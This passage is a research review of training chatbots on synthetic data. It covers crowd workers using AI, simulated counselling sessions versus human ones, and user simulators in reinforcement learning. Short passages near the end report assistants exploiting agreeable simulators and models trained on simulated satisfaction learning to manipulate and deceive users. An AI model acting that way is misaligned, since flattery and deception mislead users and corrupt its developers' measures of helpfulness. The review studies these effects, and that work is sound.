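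A larger study of 928 people on Prolific, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, compared keystrokes with the length of the answers and found a similar rate, about 9%. Self-reported rates can be much higher. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants from another online sample said they used language models to help with open-ended questions. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing model-written answers.

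These rates come from surveys and other written answers, not from preference labelling. A rater who clicks on the better of two replies has no need to paste in AI text, but could still ask a chatbot which to choose. The risk is more direct when workers write example replies, explanations or whole dialogues, such as those in ESConv, which the next section covers. The suspected AI answers in Xu and Malkin's survey were longer than the others and more alike, so a developer who pays for writing from a range of people may get text that reads more like one model's output.

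The usual safeguards against crowd workers using AI help only a little. Filtering out fast workers would miss most AI users, who tended to take longer than everyone else. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and none showed signs of it, but only four in 50 had shown signs without the request. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the participants then gave worthless answers, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. Choosing a better platform made far more difference than any of these. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study came from Prolific, so a few of the 94 may have used AI, but probably too few to explain why they missed so much endorsement.

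### Which questions belong to lay raters

One reason to use lay raters is that they resemble the people a general chatbot serves. A psychologist's licence gives her no special authority to decide how formal a chatbot should be, whether a joke is funny or what counts as a fair summary of an argument about immigration. Nearly all of Kirk and colleagues' participants thought it important that a model be factual, but their answers on whether it should reflect their own values were spread widely around the middle of the scale. Experts can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what people want.

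Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the developer's judgment to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. In the first role, a good rater answers as the developer would. In the second, the rater needs relevant knowledge, which for a question about drug doses means medical training. But if the fact is what the public finds offensive, a representative sample of ordinary people is the right source.

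Raters have the authority to decide for the public only if they are also a representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by the result. Forty contractors or 100 English-speaking Prolific users don't have that authority. When raters do act for the public, their disagreement is not an error, so a developer shouldn't exclude raters who disagree with the majority.

Lay raters are poorly placed to judge whether a medical claim is true, whether a reply has left out an essential warning, or whether a user who mentions hopelessness is in danger. They can't notice that a warning is missing if they don't know it was needed. Their preferences may also conflict with their interests. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want humanlike chatbots despite evidence that these can cause harm. Recognising endorsement takes practice more than medical knowledge, and even the experts often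 disagreed about it. Training lay raters on worked examples might help, though Chi and colleagues did not test this.

Many replies raise both kinds of question. Coyne recommends splitting the judgment into parts, each with its own raters, instead of asking one group which reply is better overall. For the user panicking about tomorrow's presentation, lay raters could judge whether a reply sounds patronising, and a psychologist could judge whether it should include a question about earlier panic attacks. Only the user would find out, the next day, whether the advice helped.

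## Simulated counselling sessions compared with human ones

The Therabot team wrote its invented patients by hand, but a language model can produce thousands of counselling sessions at a small fraction of the cost. These sessions are fluent and use recognised techniques, and models trained on them score higher in tests. But the simulated clients open up too readily, and their moods depend too little on what the counsellor has just said. The sessions are therefore better for teaching a model counselling techniques than for teaching it which replies help.

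### How developers make the sessions

The simplest method is to have one model write the whole session as a script, although this means the counsellor never has to respond to anything unexpected. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, CACTUS, a public set of 31,577 English dialogues. Each dialogue starts with a negative thought and a healthier thought for the client to reach. GPT-3.5 turned the negative thought into an intake form, chose three techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and planned how the session would reach the healthier thought. GPT-4o then wrote both parts in one pass. CACTUS's developers preferred this to having two models talk to each other because human judges found the scripts more natural. They discarded about 14% of the dialogues because they were the wrong length or because GPT-3.5 scored them too low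 on a scale of therapists' competence.

In SimPsyDial, a set of 1,000 Chinese sessions, two copies of GPT-4 play the client and the counsellor. The client model receives a real online post from someone seeking help, and is told to write only a sentence or two at a time and reveal the problem gradually. The counsellor model works through three stages and, near the end, asks the client to sum up what has improved. The session stops when the counsellor says goodbye, or after 50 turns. Each model writes its turns without seeing the other's in advance, which causes problems. When Gong and colleagues made sessions with two models, the models often failed to find a stopping point, and the client sometimes started acting as the counsellor.

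PsyDial keeps the real counsellor and replaces the client. Its developers took private text sessions from a Chinese counselling platform and deleted everything the clients had written. GPT-4o then wrote new client messages, based on a public post about a similar problem. Expert counsellors replaced identifying details in the counsellor's messages, and a model adjusted the wording to suit the new client. The resulting 2,382 dialogues preserve many of the counsellors' real decisions without exposing the original clients. However, GPT-4o was given the counsellor's later messages when it wrote the client's, so the new client's messages are fitted to replies that a real client could not have known in advance.

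### Ten datasets side by side

Gong and colleagues compared these three datasets with seven others. Their human reference was ESConv, a collection of 1,300 English text chats in which one person describes a personal difficulty and a crowd worker trained in emotional support responds. ESConv dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the workers are unlikely to have pasted in a chatbot's answers. Another, AnnoMI, contains 133 transcripts of motivational interviewing sessions that people performed for training videos. The rest are fully synthetic, including three that the researchers made themselves.

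GPT-5.6 Luna labelled every message with one of 38 emotions, each of which has a distress score between 0 and 1. The scores of a client's messages, in order, form a distress trajectory. The researchers rescaled every trajectory to the same length so that they could average those from long and short conversations together.

In ESConv, 95.2% of clients were in a negative state at the start and 67.3% were in a positive one at the end. A similar share of SimPsyDial's clients started negative, but 84.2% ended positive. In one of the researchers' own two-model sets, however, only 19.5% of conversations ended positive. SimPsyDial also used two models, so the instructions probably matter more here than the number of models. The researchers told their client to doubt suggestions and their counsellor to hold back advice early on, while SimPsyDial's counsellor had to ask about improvements.

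The synthetic trajectories were also less varied. Gong and colleagues sorted all the trajectories into five typical shapes. In ESConv, the most common shape, early relief, accounted for 30% of the chats, and the rarest accounted for 12%. In an early two-model set, the client's distress stayed high throughout in 93% of the conversations. CACTUS and SimPsyDial came much closer to ESConv's mixture. Producing more conversations from a narrow set of instructions may therefore add new topics and wording but no new ways for a session to unfold.

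### Whether the client reacts to the counsellor

A conversation can follow a realistic trajectory even if the client ignores the counsellor. To check for this, Gong and colleagues measured how much the counsellor's message helps to predict the client's next state, beyond what the client's current state already indicates. This quantity is called conditional mutual information:

I(Z; Y | X) = Σ p(x, z, y) log₂ [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)]

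X is the client's current distress (low, medium or high), Z is the emotion or strategy in the counsellor's message, and Y is the client's distress in the next message. If the counsellor's message makes no difference, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and the result is 0 bits.

Suppose half of all highly distressed clients feel better in their next message, and counsellors give warm and cool replies equally often. If every client improves after a warm reply and none after a cool one, the type of reply provides 1 bit of information about whether the client improves. If 58% improve after a warm reply and 42% after a cool one, it provides only about 0.019 bits, the value for emotion in ESConv. Even between people, a single message is modestly related to how the client feels next.

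Chance patterns inflate the raw figure, so the researchers subtracted the average figure they got after shuffling the counsellor's messages among clients in the same state. A shared schedule can also produce a false connection. If a script makes the counsellor warmer and the client calmer towards the end, one will predict the other even if the two aren't reacting to each other, so the researchers shuffled messages only within the same fifth of a conversation.

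| Dataset | Who wrote it | Ends positive | Emotional coupling (bits) | Strategy coupling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Two people | 67.3% | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| AnnoMI | Two people, performing | 27.7% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| PsyDial | Real counsellor, GPT-4o as client | 56.9% | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| CACTUS | One model | 78.2% | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| PsychEval | One model | 48.0% | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| PsyChain | A chain of models | 88.2% | 0.007 | 0.004 |
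| SimPsyDial | Two models | 84.2% | 0.004 | 0.016 |

Emotional coupling was significantly weaker than in ESConv in every fully synthetic set, including the researchers' own, where it ranged from 0.001 to 0.007 bits. Some of these values are low because the clients' distress hardly changed, which left little to predict. In the early two-model set, 57% of the clients never moved between negative, neutral and positive. This can't explain the weak coupling in SimPsyDial, where clients' moods changed nearly as often as in ESConv.

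The datasets that match ESConv on one kind of coupling may do so only because of how they were generated. In CACTUS, the same model writes both the suggestion and the client who accepts it, following a single plan. In PsyDial, GPT-4o had access to what the counsellor would say next. When two models converse without such information, as in SimPsyDial, both kinds of coupling are weak.

### What extra instructions changed

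Gong and colleagues then tried to fix these faults by revising the instructions. They had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original instructions and 100 with each revised version. One revision included an instruction that the client shouldn't recover just because the conversation was nearing its end. The first message with low distress, which the researchers call recovery onset, moved from 26% to 38% of the way through the conversation, compared with 56% in ESConv.

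In another version, the client's next emotion was meant to depend on how warm and well-judged the counsellor's last message was. Emotional coupling rose from 0.001 to 0.002 bits, compared with 0.019 in ESConv. In the example above, that is like going from 52% against 48% to 53% against 47%, where the human figure is 58% against 42%. With only 100 conversations of each kind, such a small change could easily be noise.

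The researchers repeated the tests with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, recovery in these models' conversations began at 0.59, 0.42 and 0.52, much closer to ESConv than GPT-4o's 0.26. The extra instructions did not clearly improve the timing further, and with GPT-6.1 Sol the onset fell to 0.43. Very early recovery may therefore be mostly a flaw of an older model. Emotional coupling remained below 0.01 bits for all three models, with or without the extra instructions.

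### Peer supporters and machine labels

The main objection to this comparison is that ESConv's conversations aren't therapy. They are short, and the supporters were crowd workers with some training, not licensed professionals. Some of the differences probably come from the supporter's role. For example, ESConv's supporters talked about themselves in 11.9% of their messages, while the professional counsellors in PsyDial did so in only 1.2% of theirs, because their training discourages it. The synthetic counsellors in CACTUS and SimPsyDial almost never did, so on this point they are closer to professionals than ESConv's supporters are.

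AnnoMI raises a more serious doubt about coupling. People spoke both parts, but its emotional coupling is close to that of CACTUS and its strategy coupling is lower than SimPsyDial's. Using AnnoMI as the reference would make the gap between human and synthetic sessions look much smaller. It isn't an ideal reference either, because its sessions are staged and contain many short neutral messages, such as "Right" and "Okay". The comparison lacks a large set of unstaged sessions with licensed therapists in which both sides' words are intact.

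A language model also assigned all the emotions. The researchers compared its labels with those of two other models on 705 client messages, with kappas of 0.68 and 0.64, but didn't check them against people's labels. All of those messages came from ESConv, so the check didn't cover synthetic text. The Chinese datasets were machine-translated before labelling. Random labelling errors would weaken the coupling in every dataset, including ESConv. They could explain the gap only if the labels were less accurate for synthetic clients, which seems unlikely because these clients tend to state their feelings outright.

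### Clients who open up and recover too soon

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built RealCBT by transcribing 76 videos of CBT sessions from sites such as YouTube. In *Feel the Difference?*, they compared 58 of these sessions with simulated CACTUS dialogues about the same kinds of problem. They scored emotion with a fixed list of words, each rated for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control, rather than relying on a model's labels. The real counsellors' tone varied more than the simulated counsellors' and was less cheerful. Simulated clients returned to their usual mood faster after a change in pleasantness. But the pleasantness of their words varied at least as much as that of real clients' words, so the evidence on emotional range is mixed.

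Wang and colleagues also emphasise that the emotional curves of real and simulated clients were almost uncorrelated (0.014 for pleasantness). This shows very little, because the curves of two real clients were no more alike (0.015). Pairs of simulated clients had a higher correlation (0.215), which suggests that many of them follow a similar emotional course. Some of the clients classed as real may have been acting, because "CBT role play" was among the search terms.

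The study didn't measure whether clients reacted to their counsellors. *MACBT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several datasets on a related quality, how closely the speakers respond to the emotional context. RealCBT scored 0.463, CACTUS 0.347 and SimPsyDial 0.274. Gong and colleagues found the same order with ESConv as the human reference. Jiang and colleagues also scored their own new dataset, at 0.421, so they had an interest in a measure that favoured it.

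In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to check the labels, which is another way to address the doubt about them. They studied simulated depressed patients, which counsellors can use for practice. They ran seven models under two sets of instructions, basing each simulated patient on a person in one of 1,398 human conversations. A model then sorted the patients' messages by whether the person was stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing a real change of outlook.

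Most simulated patients had moved on from the problem by about the third turn, while over 40% of the human patients were still describing it in each of the first 16 turns. Human messages averaged 18 words, and the simulators' averages ranged from 64 to 319. Between 30% and 50% of the human patients were emotionally neutral at any given turn, but simulated patients were almost never neutral after their first message. Larger models weren't reliably more realistic, and a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored best.

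Twenty mental health professionals labelled a sample of the messages, and their majority labels agreed well with the model's (kappa of about 0.7), which makes the model's labels more credible. But Hoang and colleagues don't provide an independent human reference, since 923 of their human conversations come from ESConv. The professionals described the less convincing patients as too polished and too quick to propose solutions.

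*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) compared simulated clients with human clients from AnnoMI and KokoroChat, in which trained counsellors role-play both sides. The human clients' turns were short at first, grew longer as the session developed, and became short again near the end. Simulated clients generally gave their longest answers at the start. They were also more likely to ask for advice and express positive feelings, and less likely to give short answers. The rewritten client messages in PsyDial resembled the simulated ones, so pairing them with real counsellor messages was not enough to make them realistic.

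### What licensed psychologists found

For *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), five licensed psychologists labelled every therapist turn in 19 human and 18 synthetic transcripts, using ten "moves" such as asking a question, challenging a belief or teaching a skill. The human transcripts came from a licensed collection of therapy sessions and training demonstrations. On these transcripts, the psychologists' average agreement was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), and a classifier built on a language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The classifier then labelled the rest of the material.

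In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra each received the first part of a human session and wrote the therapist's next turn. All three asked questions more often than the human therapists, sometimes even when the client had already said enough to move on. They would carry on with an exercise the therapist had started, such as slow breathing, but rarely started one themselves. When the models ran whole sessions with a simulated client, skill-building almost disappeared. They also rarely explained how a psychological problem works, although GPT 5.6 Terra did so much more often in the sessions it ran itself.

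A few strategies dominate in all the synthetic sets, but not every synthetic counsellor asks too many questions. The strategy a counsellor overuses depends on its model and instructions. In SimPsyDial, only 18% of the counsellor's messages were questions, but 49% were suggestions. In PsychEval, questions and suggestions each made up about 47%. In ESConv, by contrast, no single strategy accounted for more than 24% of the human supporters' messages.

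Baldo and colleagues turned the ten moves into tools, so that a model had to choose one before writing its reply. This roughly halved the average difference between the models' mix of moves and the therapists', whereas listing the same moves in the instructions had little effect. Even with the tools, skill-building made up at most 2% of the moves when the models led the session.

The comparison is limited because the human sessions were spoken, and a therapist who can see a client's face may need fewer questions. The researchers, most of whom work for the digital health company Sword Health, describe how models differ from therapists without judging which approach is better. They didn't measure how clients reacted, so the study can't confirm the weak coupling, though it does support the finding that synthetic counsellors have a narrow repertoire.

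### What training on simulated sessions improves

Despite these faults, training on simulated sessions raises test scores. Jiang and colleagues had two models produce 2,000 Chinese CBT sessions, with clients based on anonymised counselling reports, and fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on these sessions. GPT-4 then rated sessions with 100 virtual patients on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Professionalism | Authenticity |
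|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 | 1.98 |
| General mental health dialogues | 2.08 | 2.11 |
| Simulated CBT sessions | 2.48 | 2.12 |
| Simulated CBT sessions, then preference training | 2.62 | 2.25 |

The simulated sessions raised professionalism by 0.74 points and authenticity by only 0.14. Compared with general mental health dialogues, they raised professionalism by 0.40 points and authenticity by almost nothing. This would be expected if the sessions teach CBT methods well but little about how real conversations unfold.

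For *DiaCBT*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined generation with expert review. They created 108 simulated cases of five sessions each, using annotated transcripts of CBT sessions as examples, and kept only about 73% of the generated segments after screening. A model trained on this dataset was better at imitating a CBT psychologist in both automatic and human evaluations. The researchers tested the model on simulated clients because they considered recruiting people with mental health problems too risky.

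Qi and Inaba tried to improve existing synthetic dialogues by lengthening them. They trained a planner on KokoroChat to predict the sequence of acts in a full session, such as a question, a short answer and then a reflection. Another model used each plan to expand a brief dialogue. Two model judges then scored the quality of expanded dialogues from a set called SmileChat. The average score out of 5 was 2.49 without a plan, 3.56 with a plan meant for a different dialogue, and 4.28 with the right plan. More than half of the gain therefore came from having a human-like plan, even one that didn't match the dialogue. A model trained on over 10,000 expanded dialogues did better than publicly available Chinese counselling models.

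These tests mostly measure whether a session looks like competent counselling to a judge, often another language model. They can't show whether a real person would feel better. If a simulated client cooperates with everyone, even a poor counsellor will seem to succeed. Hoang and colleagues warn that overly cooperative simulated users can inflate a system's scores. The Therabot trial involved real patients, but it couldn't separate the effect of the dialogues from the effects of other factors.

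None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on dialogues with strong and weak coupling and then compared how they performed in conversations with real users. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that training on weakly coupled dialogues harms a model, but this effect has not been measured.

### Which skills the sessions can teach

The likely harm depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the counsellor's messages, so an unrealistic client reaction afterwards may do limited damage. The model can still learn how to name a distorted thought, phrase an open question, set an agenda and end with a task for the week. CACTUS is a reasonable source for these skills. PsyDial may be a better one, because professionals made most of the counsellor's decisions, though a model later changed some of the wording.

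Models trained by imitation do less well in situations that are rare in their training data. If the simulated clients explain themselves fully, the model has few examples of how to respond to someone who writes "I don't know", turns down a suggestion, or still feels terrible when the conversation ends. It may also learn to ask questions and make suggestions much more often than it teaches a skill. Developers could fill some of these gaps by including difficult clients in the instructions for the simulation, or by having trained people play them.

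The simulated sessions are least suitable for teaching a model to judge from the client's reaction whether its last reply helped. Reinforcement learning with a simulated client depends on those reactions, so if the client improves almost regardless of the reply, the model would be rewarded for good and bad counselling alike. The CBT techniques are specific to counselling, but this weakness could also affect ordinary chat if a simulated user says the advice worked whatever it was.

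## Assistants trained with simulated users

Nobody has measured how much unresponsive simulated clients harm a counselling model, but there is a more direct test for ordinary chat. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had people compare the resulting assistants. People saw an improvement when the simulator had learned from real users' messages, but not when it was a model told to play a user.

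### The training loop

A user simulator lets developers train an assistant on whole conversations instead of single replies. In Suh and colleagues' version, each conversation has a hidden goal, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. A language model wrote these goals by summarising what real users had wanted in logged conversations. Only the simulator receives the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from the messages. Each sends up to five messages. Two judge models then receive the conversation and the goal, and each scores the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10.

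The assistant has five conversations for each goal, and the training algorithm compares their scores. If the scores are 8, 6, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6, so the algorithm makes the replies in the first conversation more likely and those in the last two less likely. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight graphics processors.

The judges decide which replies count as good, but only in the situations the simulator produces. If a simulated user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation answers every question fully and is grateful for the first plan, the assistant never practises with someone who types "idk", ignores the question or comes back with a different worry. The judges then can't correct how it responds to such a user.

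In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) work out how far this mismatch between training and use can mislead a developer. Let δᵢ measure how much the simulator and real users differ, at turn i, in how likely they are to send each possible message. Let R be the largest possible reward for a turn. Over H turns, the assistant's expected reward with real users differs from its expected reward in simulation by at most

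R × [H·δ₀ + (H − 1)·δ₁ + … + 1·δ₍H₋₁₎]

Early errors count most because they affect every later turn. If every turn has the same error δ, the bracket comes to 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten, so doubling the conversation's length nearly quadruples the worst-case gap. The actual gap may be much smaller.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues kept the starting assistant, the judges and the algorithm the same and varied only the simulator. The simplest simulator was a model instructed to play a user, which is the usual method. A second also started from a real user's opening message. A third added personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors. The fourth was the same underlying model, fine-tuned on about 269,000 WildChat conversations to predict what the real user wrote next and when the user stopped. It also started from real opening messages.

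For the main test, 283 people recruited through Prolific each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from whichever reply they chose. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did moderately better, winning 58.1% against the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

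Participants often described the winning assistant's replies as personal and natural, though some found them too long or too literary. They often found that the role-play-trained assistant was stiff and overused bullet points. The participants were lay raters, but lay people are well placed to judge help with their own writing.

The human study left out the two better role-playing simulators. The simplest simulator also invents the opening message, so some of the difference people noticed could come from unrealistic openings rather than unrealistic reactions. The researchers used automated tests to compare all four simulators, including WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of the WildChat release. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three judge models not used in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

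| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play throughout | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| The same, with varied personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Suh and colleagues credit methods such as personas with improving role-play, but their direct comparisons suggest that the real opening messages accounted for most of the improvement. The assistant trained with real openings beat the one trained without them 55.2% of the time. Adding personas brought a win rate of only 51.0%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the persona version 58.5% of the time, so realistic reactions after the opening message also matter.

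A larger model did not make role-play reliably more useful. The win rate against the untrained assistant was 61.3% with a 14-billion-parameter simulator and 63.3% with a newer 32-billion-parameter one, a difference within the margin of error. Fine-tuned simulators did benefit from size, but only at 32 billion parameters, where the win rate was 75.0%, compared with 68.4% at 14 billion and 67.9% at 7 billion. The researchers suggest that a stronger model playing a user writes more fluent messages but not more typical ones, whereas fine-tuning lets it use its extra capacity to imitate real users more closely.

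The benefit also depended on the task. Compared with the simplest role-play, training with the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues think this is because success there depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. The reward probably matters too, since their judges scored general helpfulness, while Wang and colleagues rewarded a correct final answer. Their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics conversations with simulated students rose from 82.3% to 91.5%.

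The assistant in the human study had only 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A stronger assistant may already handle awkward users well and gain less, or it may be better at finding a simulator's weaknesses. All the conversations were in English, and participants tested the assistant only on writing tasks.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured what role-playing models get wrong. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same customer-service agent, based on GPT-5.2.

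| Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Names, order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

A person typically says they need help with a return and gives a first name. A simulator may give a full name, email address, order number and order date in one message, so the agent never has to ask for them. When the agent fails, people sometimes call the situation ridiculous, while simulators tend to politely suggest trying something else. The agent therefore completed more tasks with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

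Simulators also rate some qualities more leniently than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by more than half the length of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final state of the database with the expected one, could not replace people's opinions. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful.

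The human participants in this comparison were paid to follow instructions and had no real parcel to return. Actual customers may be angrier, vaguer or more persistent, in which case the true gap is larger. The researchers also identified many of the behaviours by matching words, which is only approximate. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap outside customer service too. It tested 24 simulators on coding and writing, and found that they had invented some behaviours.

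One result seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' findings. UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, scored only 62.0 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. This is probably because WildChat users bring their own loosely defined requests, whereas these tasks require the simulator to follow a detailed brief. Training on logs seems to make a simulator realistic only for the kind of conversation the logs contain.

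Better instructions do not necessarily make simulated users more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their own findings, its resemblance score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some behaviours became more like people's, but others became less like them.

### Learning the simulator's quirks

An assistant can also learn habits that work only on the simulator. If the assistant confidently presents a poor edit to a document, a person would probably object, but an agreeable simulator accepts the edit with thanks. The conversation then looks successful to a judge, and training reinforces the habit.

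Wang and colleagues found that simulators working from instructions alone often accepted wrong answers or revealed the correct one, which they had been shown so that they could respond sensibly. Training with such a simulator lowered the assistant's document-editing score, which measures overlap with the intended final text, from 32.2 to 26.1. The researchers attribute the drop to both faults, but the leaked answers seem the likelier cause because the reward came from the final document, not the user's approval. An assistant that has learned to wait for the answer will do badly with a user who doesn't supply it.

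One way to detect this kind of learning is to replace the simulator after training. In Suh and colleagues' tests, when the user was the simplest role-play simulator, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator was the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. Results were similar with another simulator, built from different WildChat conversations, that wasn't used to train either assistant. The experiment can't show whether the role-play-trained assistant's score dropped because it had exploited its partner's quirks or because it had never practised with difficult users.

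The same results also give reason to doubt the judges. With the fine-tuned simulator, which it hadn't trained with, the role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, which scored 60.9. Yet participants in the human study did not prefer it. The training judges may have been rewarding something that people don't value, such as a structure that looks thorough. This doesn't undermine the comparison between simulators, because all the trained assistants had the same judges, but it is a reason to distrust gains that only model judges have confirmed.

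### Attempts to repair simulators

Several groups have tried to make simulators more realistic. One approach is adversarial training, in which a second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a simulator fine-tuned on up to 160,000 real sessions with the mental health chatbot Ash. The discriminator identifies the two messages in each simulated session that seem least real. The simulator then writes eight alternatives to each, and Direct Preference Optimization trains it towards the most convincing ones. The researchers did this three times, with a new discriminator each time.

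Members of the team then tried to pick the real session from each pair. They were right 67% of the time before the adversarial training and 55% after it, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 100 pairs for each version, the drop could be due to chance. These judges also knew the simulator's habits, so they were probably harder to fool than strangers. The simulator also became better at predicting which of 14 chatbot versions would fail most often with real users, with the correlation rising from 0.53 to 0.78. This makes it useful for testing chatbots, but Zhu and colleagues did not train one with it.

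Wang and colleagues repaired their simulator by fine-tuning it, which they call calibration. The assistant's editing score then rose to 34.6, above the untrained model's 32.2. The dialogues they used for fine-tuning came from a much larger model playing the user, although they describe the method as aligning the simulator with human behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a small simulator can usefully imitate a large one, but not that either resembles a person. Training on fixed conversations, without a simulator, gave 33.8, too close to 34.6 to count as worse.

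Another approach has the simulator rate the simulated user's satisfaction. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private assessment before each message, including a rating of the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5. These ratings can replace the judge's scores, which cuts the computation needed for training by more than half. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the private assessments in the training data from WildChat conversations, and the real users did not write them.

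The simulators' ratings were only a rough guide to what people thought. When the researchers compared them with ratings that people had given in 909 other conversations, the correlation was 0.38 for both the smallest and the largest simulator. For the same models working from instructions alone, it was 0.24 and 0.34 respectively.

They then trained a very small assistant with several simulators and tested it only on WildBench, with a model as judge. The share of requirements met rose from 28.8% to 39.8% with an ordinary role-playing simulator and to 41.4% with the new one, so the ordinary simulator already produced most of the gain. With the same outside judge, a simulator fine-tuned on logs beat role-play by only 0.8 percentage points. In the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues' study, where both simulators also started from real messages, the difference was 4.9 points. The two studies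 used different models and judges, but the advantage of log-trained simulators may be smaller than the first experiment suggests.

Using the simulated user's satisfaction as the reward can also teach an assistant to manipulate and deceive the user. Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on simulated users' feedback did this. A simulator that predicts satisfaction more accurately won't prevent it if flattery satisfies real users.

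The newest attempt is Meta's *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's accounts of why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. It also trained the simulator to show 13 awkward behaviours found in that data, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually changing the goal, or not answering a clarifying question.

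Phan and colleagues report that, on the customer-service tasks Zhou and colleagues used, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4 to 84.4% of the time with leading general-purpose models as users. With simulators trained for the purpose, its success rate was within about 10 points of its rate with people. Zhou and colleagues had reported the same 63.6% with people for an agent based on GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, the gap reflects a better agent as well as easier users.

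Phan and colleagues then trained assistants with either their simulator or GPT-5.5 playing the user, and tested them with nine simulators not used in training. The assistant trained with their simulator did better with all nine, scoring 29.5 on average against 26.1. This is a much harder test than reusing the training simulator, but five of the nine were general-purpose models, which may share the same cooperative tendencies.

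People have helped test some of the simulators. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), 360 people saw a user's earlier messages and tried to tell that user's real next message from a simulated one. But a simulator can write convincing single messages and still be too easy to satisfy over a whole conversation. None of the assistants that Wang, Naous, Phan and their colleagues trained with repaired simulators was tested with people. The evidence for the effect on real users is still the study of 283 people.

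### Realism that comes from logs

The simulator that did best in that study was itself built from WildChat logs. It reproduces the habits of WildChat's users, such as stopping abruptly or leaving out details, and even role-play improved most when it used their opening messages. The experiment is therefore good evidence that simulation works as a training method, but it does little to show that simulated data can replace data from real people.

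A developer who has logs could also train on them directly. Suh and colleagues tried this by having the assistant write a single reply at each point in a real conversation, which the same judges then scored. On WildBench, the resulting assistant won 49.3% of its comparisons with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, effectively a tie, and beat all the assistants trained with role-play. WildBench favours direct training because it also tests single replies to a fixed history. In full conversations with five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher with each one, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The human study did not include the directly trained assistant.

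A simulator responds to what the assistant in training says. In a log, the user is replying to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so if the new assistant asks a good clarifying question, the log contains no answer to it. A simulator can answer, so training can reward the assistant for asking. Developers can also run practice conversations with a half-trained model without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

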